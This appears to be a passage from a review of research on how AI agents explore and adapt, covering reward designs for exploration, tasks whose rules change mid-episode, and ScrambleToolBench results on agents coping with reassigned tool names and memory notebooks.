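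Each new attempt began from the same starting point, so what the agent had learned from a failure remained true. These results are evidence that agents can learn unfamiliar tasks faster, but not that they can detect change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) suggests ways to add change to existing tests, such as delaying the evidence of a change or showing the agent outdated observations.

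### Why the results disagree

The two methods that improved performance rewarded results rather than activity. The coverage reward was given only for facts that the simulator could confirm, and training across attempts gave a reward only if a later attempt succeeded. Forced probing increased the number of questions, whatever they were about, and the bonus for exploratory fixes rewarded attempts whether or not the agent had understood the problem.

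They also trained agents to use what the agents found, which forced probing did not. GPT-6 Sol misread its own probes, and Grok-4.20 repeatedly tried methods that had already failed. Both failed to use evidence they already had, so more exploration would not necessarily correct either problem.

The timing of changes may also matter. Agents rewarded for coverage explored a home that did not change during the task. In the factory episodes, some of what the agents had learned became false halfway through, so they also had to work out which old evidence to discard. None of these experiments trained an agent for coverage and then changed the rules during an episode.

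A capable agent can sometimes make up for poor reasoning by taking more actions. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents five tasks to complete using 28 software tools with meaningless names, and reassigned seven of the names to different tools between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 still completed all 20 episodes, but averaged 194 actions per episode, compared with 116 when the names did not change.

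Most of those extra actions were avoidable. Suppose the name that used to read files now checks the network. The agent can try the network tool's old name next, because another tool must now have it. By repeating this step, it can find the file reader in at most six extra calls, and the extra calls average about 17 over an episode. The method requires the agent to have identified every tool before the first change, and Sonnet 5 had used only about 22 of the 28 by then. Even in later tasks, it did not use the method consistently and mostly searched by trial and error.

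Trial and error often failed when agents could take only a few actions. Toh and colleagues combined the changing names with random tool failures and a limit of ten actions for parts of some tasks. Sonnet 5 then completed none of the 20 episodes, and the best model without added memory, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed five. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a permanent notebook for what it had learned about the tools raised its completion rate from 20 to 50 per cent. But a notebook can also preserve mistakes. When only the names changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with a notebook than without one.
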